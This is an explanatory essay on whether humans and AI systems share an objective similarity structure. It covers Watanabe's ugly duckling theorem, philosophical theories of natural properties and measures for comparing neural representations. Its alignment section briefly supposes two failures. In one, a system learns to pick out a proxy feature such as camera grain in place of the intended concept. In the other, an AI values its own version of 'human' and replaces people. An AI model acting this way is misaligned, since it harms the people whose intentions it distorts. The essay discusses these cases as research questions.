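# Is there an objective similarity structure that humans and AI could share?

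## What it would mean for humans and AI to share an objective similarity structure

A similarity structure is the pattern of which things are more alike and which are less alike. People have one. For example, almost everyone finds an orange more like a lemon than like a cucumber. An artificial neural network also has one, because it turns every input into a list of numbers, and some of those lists are closer together than others. Philosophers have long argued over whether anything in the world makes one such pattern correct. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience now run experiments on a related question, whether separately built systems, including humans, end up with the same pattern.

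Suppose a person and a machine each sort four photographs, of an orange, a lemon, a banana and a cucumber, into two piles. The person sorts by shape, putting the orange with the lemon and the banana with the cucumber. The machine sorts by the faint grain that each camera's sensor leaves in an image. It puts the orange with the banana and the lemon with the cucumber, because one camera took the first pair and another took the second. The grain is too fine for people to see, so the machine's piles look random to them. But the grain is real, and it is the right thing to sort by for some jobs, such as tracing a forged picture. However, anyone who asks this machine for more pictures like the orange will get other pictures from the same camera, whatever they show.

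A feature is any property on which items can differ, such as elongation, colour or sensor grain. A concept is a grouping, such as "citrus fruit", that a learner uses to classify things and draw conclusions about them. A representation is the internal state that an input produces in a brain or a model. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network's representation of a set of inputs as a table with one row per input and one column per artificial neuron. Choosing a way to compare two rows gives the table a similarity structure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare rows by their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and they treat two systems as agreeing to the extent that their similarity structures are alike.

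The person and the machine saw the same photographs but counted different properties or gave them different weights. They had to favor some properties over others because, by Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, any two distinguishable things share equally many properties if every logically possible property counts the same. It remains an open question what determines which properties each one favors.

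### Three claims

Talk of an objective similarity structure that humans and AI share tends to run together three claims:

1. The world fixes some similarity structure. Certain groupings mark real divisions, whoever does the grouping.
2. Different learners converge on one similarity structure, provided they are capable enough and see enough.
3. Humans and AI systems in fact share one.

Even if the world has an objective similarity structure, learners might not converge on it. If chemistry has found the real divisions among minerals, gold belongs with silver and not with pyrite. But a learner that could only see would group gold with pyrite, as many prospectors did, and one that could only measure density would group it with tungsten, which is almost exactly as dense. Neither would find the real division, and they would not agree with each other. Huh and colleagues concede that their own hypothesis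 has a limit of this kind. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so systems with different senses may never arrive at identical representations.

AI systems could converge on a similarity structure that humans don't share. Suppose every image network learned to sort images by sensor grain because grain helps predict the next pixel. The networks would agree with one another, but people wouldn't sort images this way because their eyes cannot resolve the grain. A convergence result applies only to learners that meet its conditions, so we would also need to show that humans meet them.

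Agreement between humans and AI is also weak evidence, taken alone, that the world fixes what they agree on, because one may have copied the other. A model that learns to reproduce the captions people write will follow human groupings even where these are conventional, as with the border between blue and green. An intermediate position is that there is no privileged list of properties in nature, but the situation all learners share (limited memory, a need to predict) favours some features over others. A similarity structure with that origin would be objective in a weaker sense.

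Only the claim about humans and AI matters directly for the safety of present systems. The other two bear on whether the agreement between humans and AI will last. If that agreement comes from human captions, it could disappear in a system that learns mostly from other data.

### Why it matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People's intentions involve concepts, such as patients and comfort in an instruction to keep the patients comfortable. If a system has similar concepts, training or a direct intervention might attach a goal to them. If it doesn't, the goal will attach to whatever is nearest, which may match the human concept in every case that anyone checks but differ from it in later cases. For example, if one camera took all the citrus pictures in a collection, a system rewarded for picking out citrus fruit could learn to pick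 out pictures from that camera instead.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth noted that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum states, so any precise statement of what they want needs a translation between those everyday objects and an AI's internal terms. Such a translation would exist if his natural abstraction hypothesis is right that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on about the same summaries of the world. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth argued that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI's terms and the usual technical proposals for alignment remain options. If it fails badly, the AI cannot follow an instruction as its author meant it, because it cannot represent the meaning, and researchers who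 inspect its internals will find only rough correlations with human concepts. An AI that valued keeping humans around would then value its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Wentworth admits that it is an oversimplification to say no translation would exist, and thinks the likelier problem is a translation so long that instilling it would take very high precision. He gave the pessimistic view, that the hypothesis fails badly, a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

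He attributes that view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His reply to Wentworth's post is milder and more useful. It would not surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts that concern actions, and a much worse one for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not in the environment, and a machine with nothing like effort may have no such category. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective. Another commenter objected that any system that predicts people well will need variables for what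 people want, whatever those wants depend on. Yudkowsky also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether machine learning can aim a system at a chosen target at all, even when a manageable translation exists.

Both men can therefore expect humans and AI to agree about electrons, and probably about fruit. Evidence that networks and people group photographs of objects in similar ways counts against the extreme 2022 wording. It counts much less against the later version, which places the mismatch in concepts that such photographs barely cover.

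### How to compare two similarity structures

Comparing the piles is not enough because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. Comparing the representations directly is also difficult. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts that in the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing how two people represent an object by comparing positions in each brain's space of possible activity. But two brains have no common axes, and neither do two networks. The thousandth neuron of one network, for example, has no counterpart in another.

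Researchers use several measures to avoid this problem, and four matter most here. A toy version of the fruit example shows how much their results can differ. In it, the person represents each photograph by one number, its elongation (orange 0, lemon 1, banana 4, cucumber 6). Three machines represent the same photographs. The "stretched" machine moves the long fruit further away. The "swapped" machine exchanges the two items within each pair. The "camera" machine stores two numbers for each photograph, the person's elongation number and a grain number, which is 0 for the first camera and 20 for the second. The scores compare each machine with the person.

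| Machine | Orange | Lemon | Banana | Cucumber | RSA | CKA | Mutual k-NN (k = 1) | Linear prediction of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Camera | 0, 0 | 1, 20 | 4, 0 | 6, 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to relate models to brain data even though a model's units do not correspond one to one with the data's channels. The analyst records the dissimilarity of every pair of items within each system, then correlates the two tables. Four items make six pairs, and N items make N(N − 1)/2. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which compares only the order of the entries. The person's distances are orange–lemon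 1, banana–cucumber 2, lemon–banana 3, orange–banana 4, lemon–cucumber 5 and orange–cucumber 6. The stretched machine keeps that order and scores 1.00, although its two groups are now much further apart. The swapped machine keeps the two closest pairs but reverses the order of the other four. So RSA does not depend on which unit does what or, in its usual form, on the actual sizes of the distances. People's judgements of how alike two things are can also fill a table directly, without any brain measurements.

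Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of pairs, but it fills them with inner products and keeps their sizes. Let X and Y hold the two representations, one row per item, after the analyst has subtracted each column's mean. In the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend for most purposes,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

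where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations, reflections and any overall change of scale. It does not ignore the relative size of features, and one that varies widely will dominate. Kornblith and colleagues defend this on the ground that networks with different random starting points develop similar directions of greatest variation, so that size carries information. The camera machine shows the price. It contains the person's feature exactly and scores 0.15, because grain varies over 20 units and elongation over 6.

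Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN) is simpler. For each item, the analyst finds the k closest others in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k, then averages over the items. The swapped machine gets the maximum score of 1, since the orange's nearest neighbour is still the lemon and the banana's is still the cucumber. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything beyond the k-th neighbour. It therefore measures local agreement, whereas RSA and CKA measure agreement across the whole pattern. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this contrast mixes two differences. Mutual k-NN considers only nearby items, and only which items they are, so either restriction could explain a disagreement with CKA.

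Linear prediction drops the tables. The analyst fits each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the machine's numbers and reports the share of variation that the best fit explains:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

with X for the person, Y for the machine and B for the best weights. The camera machine now scores a perfect 1.00, because the fit can give elongation a weight of one and grain a weight of zero. Linear prediction ignores how prominent a feature is in the predicting system, and it ignores whatever else that system contains. It also depends on direction: predicting the camera machine from the person gives 0.15. And it can be too easy. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score which is indifferent to all invertible linear transformations of a representation gives the same result for every representation with as many independent features as items. In the fruit example, a machine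 with four independent random numbers per photograph would "predict" the person perfectly, which is why a fit means little until someone tests it on fresh items.

The camera machine scores 1.00 on one measure and close to zero on the others, and which measure matters depends on the purpose. Good linear prediction may be enough for someone who wants to find a human concept inside a machine and attach a goal to it, but someone who wants the machine to generalize from a handful of examples as a person would needs the similarity structures themselves to match. The measures rarely disagree this much on real models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites correlations, across a collection of models, of 0.73 between scores from ridge regression (linear prediction with a penalty on large weights) and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA.

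These scores mean little without a baseline, because even unrelated systems score above zero, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. For mutual k-NN with n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is a third in the fruit example. For CKA, the chance level rises with the number of features relative to the number of items, so wider networks look more alike than they are. Many studies also inflate the score by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match. To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle how items are paired across the two systems, recompute the score each time, and count only the excess over the shuffled scores.

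Shuffling does not address the effect of item choice. If the first camera photographs both round fruits and the second both long ones, the camera machine orders all six pairs as the person does. Its RSA score rises from 0.14 to 1.00, although the way it works has not changed. Dujmović and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, found that high RSA scores are easy to obtain between systems that classify objects differently. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured the effect of item choice for speech, where acoustics gives an independent account of how vowels ought to be arranged. Across fifteen languages, speech and audio models recovered that arrangement better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many,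 moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Such changes altered the ranking of the languages but not that of the models.

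## The ugly duckling theorem and what it proves

The physicist Satosi Watanabe named the ugly duckling theorem, in his 1969 book *Knowing and Guessing*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story about a duckling that looks nothing like the rest of its brood and turns out to be a swan. According to the theorem, if every property counts equally, a duckling and a swan have exactly as much in common as two swans do. The proof of this surprising result takes only a few lines of counting.

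### The proof

Given n things, no two exactly alike, we can treat each property as the class of things that have it. If we allow every class, however odd its membership, there are 2^n classes, because each thing is either in a given class or not.

Let x and y be any two of the things. If a class contains both, only n − 2 decisions remain, so 2^(n−2) classes contain both. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) classes contain x but not y, 2^(n−2) contain y but not x, and 2^(n−2) contain neither. These numbers depend only on n, not on the choice of x and y.

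An obvious measure of resemblance is the number of properties that two things share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. For every pair it comes to

2^(n−2) / (2^(n−2) + 2^(n−2) + 2^(n−2)) = 1/3.

A measure that also gives credit for the properties both things lack comes to 1/2, again for every pair.

### Three ducks

In an example that goes back to Watanabe, three ducks stand in a line. Duck A is first and white, duck B is white but not first, and duck C is neither. The three ducks can form eight classes, and each class has a property built from "first" and "white" that picks it out.

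| Members | A property that picks them out |
|---|---|
| none | first but not white |
| A | first |
| B | white but not first |
| C | not white |
| A, B | white |
| A, C | first if and only if white |
| B, C | not first |
| A, B, C | white or not white |

A duck has the property "first if and only if white" if it is both first and white, or neither. A and B share two properties, "white" and the trivial "white or not white". A has two that B lacks ("first" and "first if and only if white"), and B has two that A lacks ("white but not first" and "not first"). A and B therefore share two of the six properties that at least one of them has, or 1/3. The other two pairs give the same result. For example, A and C share "first if and only if white" and the trivial property.

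Some pairs of ducks can be more similar than others once only some properties count. Suppose that only "first" and "white" count, and that the distance between two ducks is the number of these features on which they differ. A and B differ on one, B and C on one, and A and C on both, so B lies between the others. Now suppose we replace "white" with "matched", where a duck is matched if it is both first and white, or neither. This loses no information, because knowing whether a duck is first and whether it is matched tells us whether it is white, but B no longer lies between the others.

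| Features counted | A–B | B–C | A–C | Middle duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, white | 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| first, matched | 2 | 1 | 1 | C |
| white, matched | 1 | 2 | 1 | A |

Logic gives no reason to treat "white" as more basic than "matched", because each can be defined from the other in the same form. In English, "white" is the simple property, and "matched" seems contrived because it means "first if and only if white". But a speaker who grew up with "first" and "matched" would have to define "white" as "first if and only if matched", and would find that contrived.

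The theorem also applies to the four photographs of fruit. There are sixteen possible classes of these photographs, and any two photographs both belong to four of them. The person sorted the photographs by the feature "round", and the machine sorted them by "taken by the first camera". A third learner could put the orange with the cucumber and the lemon with the banana, using the feature "round if and only if taken by the first camera". Nothing in the theorem rules out this third sorting, even though nobody would sort fruit that way.

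### Why a cleverer formula does not help

A symmetry argument shows that replacing the simple count with a better formula would not make some pairs more similar than others. Relabelling the things, for instance by swapping the names of a duckling and a swan, can turn one class into another, but it leaves the full set of classes unchanged because that set already contains every possible class. A measure whose only input is the full set must therefore give a pair the same value before and after relabelling. Any pair can be turned into any other by some relabelling, so the measure must give all pairs the same value, whatever its formula.

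The argument also holds when classes are weighted only by size. Someone might give small classes more weight, on the ground that sharing a rare property is better evidence of kinship than sharing a widespread one. But every pair shares one class of two members, n − 2 classes of three members, and so on, so every pair still gets the same score. Only weights that treat classes of the same size differently can make a duckling more like another duckling than like a swan.

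### Blumson's three premises

Hardly anyone will accept that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. To find out what has to give, the philosopher Ben Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, broke the argument into three premises:

1. Any two things that differ satisfy a fixed number of possible predicates in common, and each satisfies that same number without the other.
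2. There is exactly one property for every possible predicate.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many each has without the other.

Together these entail that all pairs of different things resemble each other equally.

A predicate is a sentence with a name taken out, such as "is white". Blumson counts predicates instead of classes because one could object that an arbitrary class is not a property. He treats two predicates as one if each entails the other, so being triangular and being trilateral do not count as two similarities between the same shapes. Atoms are the most specific predicates that something could satisfy. For the result of rolling a die there are six, from "lands one" to "lands six". Every other predicate about the result is equivalent to a string of atoms joined by "or", as "lands even" is to "lands two or lands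 four or lands six". So there are 2^6 = 64 predicates. Each result satisfies 32 of them, and any two results share 16 of the 48 that at least one of them satisfies, which is 1/3 again. Blumson's earlier chapter *Pictures and Properties* gives an example closer to the ducks. If "red" and "square" are the only simple predicates, a red square and a black square share four of the twelve predicates that at least one of them satisfies.

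The theorem's conclusion holds even for finitely many predicates, although there are infinitely many possible ones and philosophers usually discuss the theorem in that form. The proof for the infinite case needs two further assumptions. The first is that every infinite collection of predicates has a possible predicate equivalent to joining them all with "or", and another for "and". The second is that the usual rules for distributing one over the other still hold. A sceptic could object that nobody can utter an infinitely long sentence. Blumson replies that some infinite lists have short equivalents ("is prime" covers two, three, five, seven and the rest), but his main answer is that the die example needs neither assumption and still gives 1/3. If anything, infinity makes matters worse, because the measure becomes one infinite number divided by another, which is undefined, so no pair comes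 out more alike than any other.

A second way out is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a property. David Lewis distinguished abundant properties, one for every predicate, from sparse ones, and wrote of the abundant ones that "sharing of them has nothing to do with similarity" (quoted in Blumson's *Two Conceptions of Similarity*). But it is hard to say which properties are sparse. Blumson tries rules stated in logical terms. One rule admits a property only if something has it. This removes predicates such as "is faster than light", but no actual thing satisfied those anyway, so the counts for actual things do not change and resemblance stays at 1/3. Another rule admits only the atoms. Each thing satisfies exactly one atom, so any two different things share no properties and have a resemblance of zero.

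David Armstrong's theory lies between these extremes. It excludes negative properties and disjunctive ones (those of the form "a or b"), but if something has two properties, their conjunction is a property too. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this theory also fails. Suppose that being red and being square are properties and that something is both. Then "red and square" is a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which is a disjunction of two properties. Since Armstrong excludes disjunctive properties, "red" can be a property only if it is the same property as "red and square". By the same reasoning, "square" is the same property as "red and square", so being red is being square. It follows that nothing has more than one property, and any two different things again have a resemblance of zero.

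A defender of Armstrong could answer that "red" is not *built* from "red and square", whatever it is logically equivalent to. That seems fair, but it relies on some properties being more basic than others, and the duck example shows that logic does not settle which are. The symmetry argument supports this. If a purely logical rule picks out a set of properties, relabelling the atoms leaves that set unchanged, so every pair comes out equally similar. The plain list "first, white" avoids this result because relabelling changes it. Blumson does not claim to have refuted every sparse theory, but he points out that weights can do anything a sparse theory can, since a sparse theory amounts to giving some properties a weight of one and the rest zero.

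### Weighting the properties

Blumson prefers to respond to the theorem by weighting properties. The resemblance between two things is then the total weight of the properties they share, divided by the total weight of the properties that at least one of them has. If "white" has a weight of 3 and each of the ducks' other properties has a weight of 1, A and B score 4/8, or 1/2, while the other two pairs score 2/8, or 1/4. The white ducks are now the most alike, as most people would say they are.

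Blumson asks how far logic can determine the weights. Conjunctions should weigh more than disjunctions, since things that are red and square have more in common than things that are red or square. His first attempt, which borrows from probability, gives each predicate a "peculiarity" between 0 and 1 and a weight of 1 minus its peculiarity. When two predicates exclude each other, the peculiarity of "a or b" is the sum of their peculiarities. But if red and yellow are equally peculiar, and so are orange and purple, then "red or orange" must weigh the same as "yellow or purple", even though red things look like orange things and yellow things don't look like purple ones. The problem is general, because if there are n atoms, and two of them have peculiarities p and q, the properties they share have a total weight of 2^(n−3)(1 − p − q), which depends on how peculiar each atom is but not on how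 the two are related.

Blumson therefore relaxes the rule, so that the peculiarity of "a or b" is *at least* the sum of the peculiarities of a and b. "Yellow or purple" can now be more peculiar than "red or orange", but the reverse is also possible. The relaxed rule thus permits the right weights without determining them. He takes no side on whether the weights measure naturalness, as Lewis thought, or importance to someone. He also concedes that having infinitely many properties is still a problem. A two-kilogram object should be more like a three-kilogram object than a ten-kilogram one, so some property such as "between one and four kilograms" must have positive weight. Infinitely many narrower ranges then each have at least that much weight, so their total weight is infinite.

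Simplicity is one possible source of weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) replaces predicates with computer programs that generate classes, and gives a program of length L the weight e^(−βL). When β is zero, all programs count equally and every pair is equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem. As β grows, the shortest programs increasingly dominate, which breaks the symmetry. But the weights also depend on the language in which the programs are written. If "white" takes one symbol and "first if and only if white" takes five, "white" weighs more. In a language that has a one-symbol word for the second predicate, "matched", and needs a longer expression for "white", the order reverses.

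### Importance, context and rates of exchange

Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, reached the same count using classes. If the universe held just three things, any two would belong together to exactly two classes. He rejected the proposal to weigh properties by importance because importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in desk, a spectator notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Similarly, suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

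Goodman also complained that calling two bags similar is too vague to be useful unless we say in what respect. But once we say they are similar in that both weigh twenty kilograms, the word "similar" is redundant, because we could just say that both weigh twenty kilograms.

Goodman's examples, which psychologists have since backed with experiments on context, are strong evidence against a single similarity structure that suits every purpose, but much weaker evidence that learners will disagree. Two pilots loading the same aircraft will both compare the bags by weight and get the same order. Any animal that needs water and is killed by acid has reason to sort the glasses as the thirsty person does. How much each property counts depends on the purpose, but once the purpose is given, it is not a matter of taste. Goodman allowed that if many laboratory methods yield closely matching maps of the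 colours, for example, then nearness on the map "has good title to be taken as a standard measure" of their similarity, though he added that the laboratory creates this measure rather than discovering it. A researcher who hopes for convergence could accept most of that and would then ask why the maps match.

Michael Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, raised a separate difficulty. Even if everyone agrees on the relevant respects, they still have to be combined into overall similarity. Suppose three candidates, Alfie, Bozo and Coco, resemble you in three respects. In the first respect the order, from most like you to least, is Alfie, Bozo, Coco. In the second it is Bozo, Coco, Alfie, and in the third Coco, Alfie, Bozo. If the majority of respects decides, Alfie is more like you than Bozo, Bozo more than Coco, and Coco more than Alfie, so the three cannot be ranked.

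Morreau shows that the problem is general by adapting Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with respects in place of voters. The theorem assumes that the overall comparison of two candidates depends only on how they compare in each respect, that a candidate at least as close to you in every respect is at least as close overall, and that the overall comparisons form a consistent ordering. If the respects can rank candidates in any combination, one respect must be a dictator, meaning that any candidate closer to you in that respect is at least as close overall, however distant it is in the others. Putting numbers on the similarities does not help if each respect has its own arbitrary unit and zero point, because then, for any two candidates, only their order in each respect is meaningful.

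Avoiding a dictator requires rates of exchange at which more similarity in one respect makes up for less in another. Morreau doubts that such rates exist. If a man who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer must his temperature come to yours to make up for it? Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, reply that the question is merely vague. If he is much hotter than you and gains one kilogram, he needs to cool only a little, but if he gains a hundred, he needs to cool a lot. They also show that there need not be a dictator once each respect is measured in numbers on a common scale. In their example, a department hires on publications alone. Alice has one book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. Brenda's record is closer to Alice's than Charlotte's is. If Alice and Brenda had only two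 articles each, Charlotte's would be closer. Any rate that makes a book worth between 3 and 39 articles gives both results.

For the learners discussed here, Kroedel and Huber have the stronger argument. A neural network stores numbers, and the distance between two of its representations adds up differences across all of them, so each network trades features off at definite rates, sensible or not. In the camera machine, for example, differences in grain outweighed differences in elongation. Morreau's argument still shows that sharing a list of features is not enough for agreement, because two learners could trade the same features off at different rates and so disagree about what resembles what. On his account, people mostly agree in their sorting because they presumably share an innate way of categorizing, which need not track any real overall similarity. If that is the whole explanation,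 it gives no reason to expect a machine to sort things the same way.

### The same symmetry in learning

Similarity matters to a learner mainly because it helps predict cases the learner has not seen. Two other problems about such predictions are closely related to the ugly duckling theorem. The older is Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The puzzle is whether we should expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, or to be grue and therefore blue.

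This is the duck example with "examined before the date" in place of "first" and "green" in place of "white", assuming that every emerald is either green or blue. "Grue" then means "examined before the date if and only if green", the property called "matched" above. Duck A corresponds to an emerald we have already seen, duck B to a later green one, and duck C to a later blue one. Those who count "green" expect the next emerald to be like B, and those who count "grue" expect it to be like C. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) makes this connection and offers a general theorem to cover both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates we may project onto new cases and those we may not. Goodman suspected that similarity could not supply this distinction.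 He noted that the next point on a graph will be like the earlier points wherever it falls, since some curve runs through all of them. He thought our habits of prediction might explain what we find similar, and not the other way round.

The other related result comes from machine learning. Suppose a learner has to guess which of the eight classes of ducks someone has in mind, and considers all eight equally likely. It is then told that A is in the class. Four classes contain A, and two of those contain B, so the chance that B is in the class is still one half, and the same is true of C. Being told about B as well does not help the learner guess about C, since one of the two remaining classes contains C and the other does not. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general form. Suppose each of n cases has k possible answers, and the learner starts with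 every rule equally likely. After it has seen m cases, k^(n−m) rules still fit. These divide evenly over the k answers for any unseen case, so the learner's guess about that case is no better than chance, however many others it has seen.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that no learning method escapes this. If a learner does better than chance in some situations, it must do worse than chance by an equal amount in others. A learner that expects green emeralds does better in worlds where they are green and worse by the same amount in worlds where they are grue. In 1980, Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well, and argued that learning is impossible without it. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that a learner is biased in this sense only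 relative to all the conclusions the data permit. This does not imply that its preference is unfair or mistaken.

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) replied to Schaffer's law in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, and their reply also applies to Watanabe. They accepted the proof but noted that it adds up performance over all possible concepts without weighting them by probability. The total therefore matters only in a uniformly random universe. If some concepts are more likely than others, a learner can do better than chance on average. Performance balances out only if the universe has certain symmetries, which we have no reason to assume in advance.

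There is good evidence that our universe lacks them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) uses the fact that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of bit strings can be shortened by k bits. Fewer than one random string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by even 11 bits, whereas real data such as photographs and text shrink far more. The paper concludes that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a learner can outperform others on average if simpler rules are more probable, although the ideal learner is computable only in the limit.

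### What a claim of convergence must explain

Watanabe's theorem shows that similarity requires weights, but not that the weights are arbitrary or that an alien mind would have different ones. Every point on a perfect sphere is like every other, so something besides its shape must determine where any poles are. The Earth's spin does this, and two astronomers who had never met would put the poles in the same place. The theorem leaves open what determines the weights and whether it is the same for everyone.

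But the theorem sets a condition that some optimistic arguments fail to meet. Some relation between the things themselves has to give a learner a reason to group them one way and not another. Humans and AI systems don't get such a reason just from living in the same world and having all the facts about which things belong to which classes, because those facts are symmetrical. Adding how often each thing occurs is not enough either. If lemons, cucumbers and oranges are equally common, a learner that knows only the classes and the frequencies could exchange lemons and cucumbers without noticing, and it has no reason to put the orange with one and not the other. A relation such as change over time can break the symmetry. For example, tadpoles turn into frogs and pebbles never do, so a learner that follows things through time has a reason to put tadpoles with frogs, whatever words it starts with.

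A relation of that kind explains agreement only among learners that can detect it and have a use for it. The world contains many such relations, including the grain shared by pictures from the same camera. So anyone who predicts that humans and machines will converge has to explain why both would give more weight to the fact that tadpoles become frogs than to which camera photographed them.

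## Whether nature itself privileges some features

Realists about similarity think the world itself determines how much each feature counts towards similarity. On this view, tadpoles belong with frogs, and "white" matters more than "first if and only if white", no matter who does the sorting or whether anyone does. A learner who weights features differently is mistaken, and careful learners should end up agreeing because they are describing the same world. Philosophers have developed several versions of this view, which differ over which features the world privileges and therefore over which concepts humans and machines should come to share.

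### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave the idea its best-known form. On his account, any class of things, actual or merely possible, is an abundant property. Lewis wrote that abundant properties "carve reality at the joints", but "everywhere else as well". Taylor, in *Naturalness*, gives the example of a neutrino, which has half a unit of spin but also belongs to the set of neutrinos and tigers.

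Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. Sharing these properties makes things resemble each other, and the properties give things their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis looked for the perfectly natural properties in what he called physics' short list, quoted in Sider's *Crash Course on Naturalness* (2024): the charges and masses of particles, their spins, and a few more. Being metallic is less than perfectly natural, but unlike being golden or wooden, it has a close-knit family of more basic properties behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis later held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

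Lewis left open what makes a property natural. Things that share a natural property might literally have a constituent in common, as David Armstrong thought. It might instead be a basic fact that some classes are natural and others aren't. Or resemblance might be the basic fact, and natural classes would be those whose members resemble one another. This last option needs a more complex relation than ordinary resemblance, one of the form "these things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble any of those", where either list may be infinite. Lewis wondered whether the option was worth this complication, though he knew of no decisive reason against it.

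Any of these would break the symmetry among the three ducks, because "white" would be natural and "first if and only if white" would not. Sider thinks the best reason to believe in such a difference is that philosophers keep needing it, for example to explain what laws of nature are. Lewis held that the laws are whatever follows from the true theory that best combines simplicity with information. But someone could introduce a predicate "F" that applies to exactly the things in worlds where some very complicated theory holds. "Everything is F" would then state the whole theory in three words, and every true generalization would become a law. Lewis solved this by letting the theory use only words for perfectly natural properties.

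Lewis also used natural properties to explain reference. Hilary Putnam had argued that if our words mean whatever makes our beliefs true, then nearly any consistent set of beliefs is true, because we can shuffle which things the words apply to without changing the truth of any sentence. This is much like the relabelling that makes all ducks equally similar. Lewis replied that, other things being equal, words refer to reasonably natural properties. On this view, the prospector who called pyrite "gold" was mistaken about pyrite, because his word did not correctly apply to both minerals.

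If Lewis was right about reference, a human word and an internal state of an AI could both refer to gold even though the human and the AI apply them to somewhat different rocks. This agreement about what they are trying to track would be useful, but it would not give them the same similarity structure, because an AI that can only see would still group pyrite with gold.

### Eleven jobs for one ranking

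Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, count eleven roles that Lewis gave to naturalness. For example, the perfectly natural properties should be enough to describe the world completely and should be independent of one another. Natural properties should also figure in simple laws, be easy to refer to, and make the things that share them similar. Dorr and Hawthorne take no side between enthusiasts and sceptics about naturalness, but propose that both ask how many of these roles any single ranking of properties could fill.

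Many different lists of properties can be both complete and independent. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if a list meets both requirements, so does the list of its properties' negations. Similarly, "first" and "matched" describe the ducks as fully as "first" and "white" do, with no more redundancy. Similarity would have to narrow the choice, but it fits poorly with the other roles that privileged properties are supposed to play.

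If a property is more natural the less its instances can differ from one another, then being both negatively charged and grue is at least as natural as being negatively charged, because things with both properties can differ no more than things that are negatively charged. The most natural properties would be complete descriptions, each true only of things that are alike in every way. If naturalness instead depends on the size of the gap between the things that have a property and the things that lack it, then every property is as natural as its negation, because the gap is the same for both. A perfectly natural property would then have a perfectly natural negation, so the perfectly natural properties could not all be independent of one another.

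A more flexible proposal gives each property a score, then calculates how similar two things are from the total score of the properties they share and the total score of the properties that only one of them has. This involves far more scores than similarities. The four photographs of fruit give six similarities and sixteen scores, so many different scorings will fit the same six similarities unless the rule for combining scores is very strange. Someone who knew exactly how similar everything was to everything else would therefore still not know which properties were natural.

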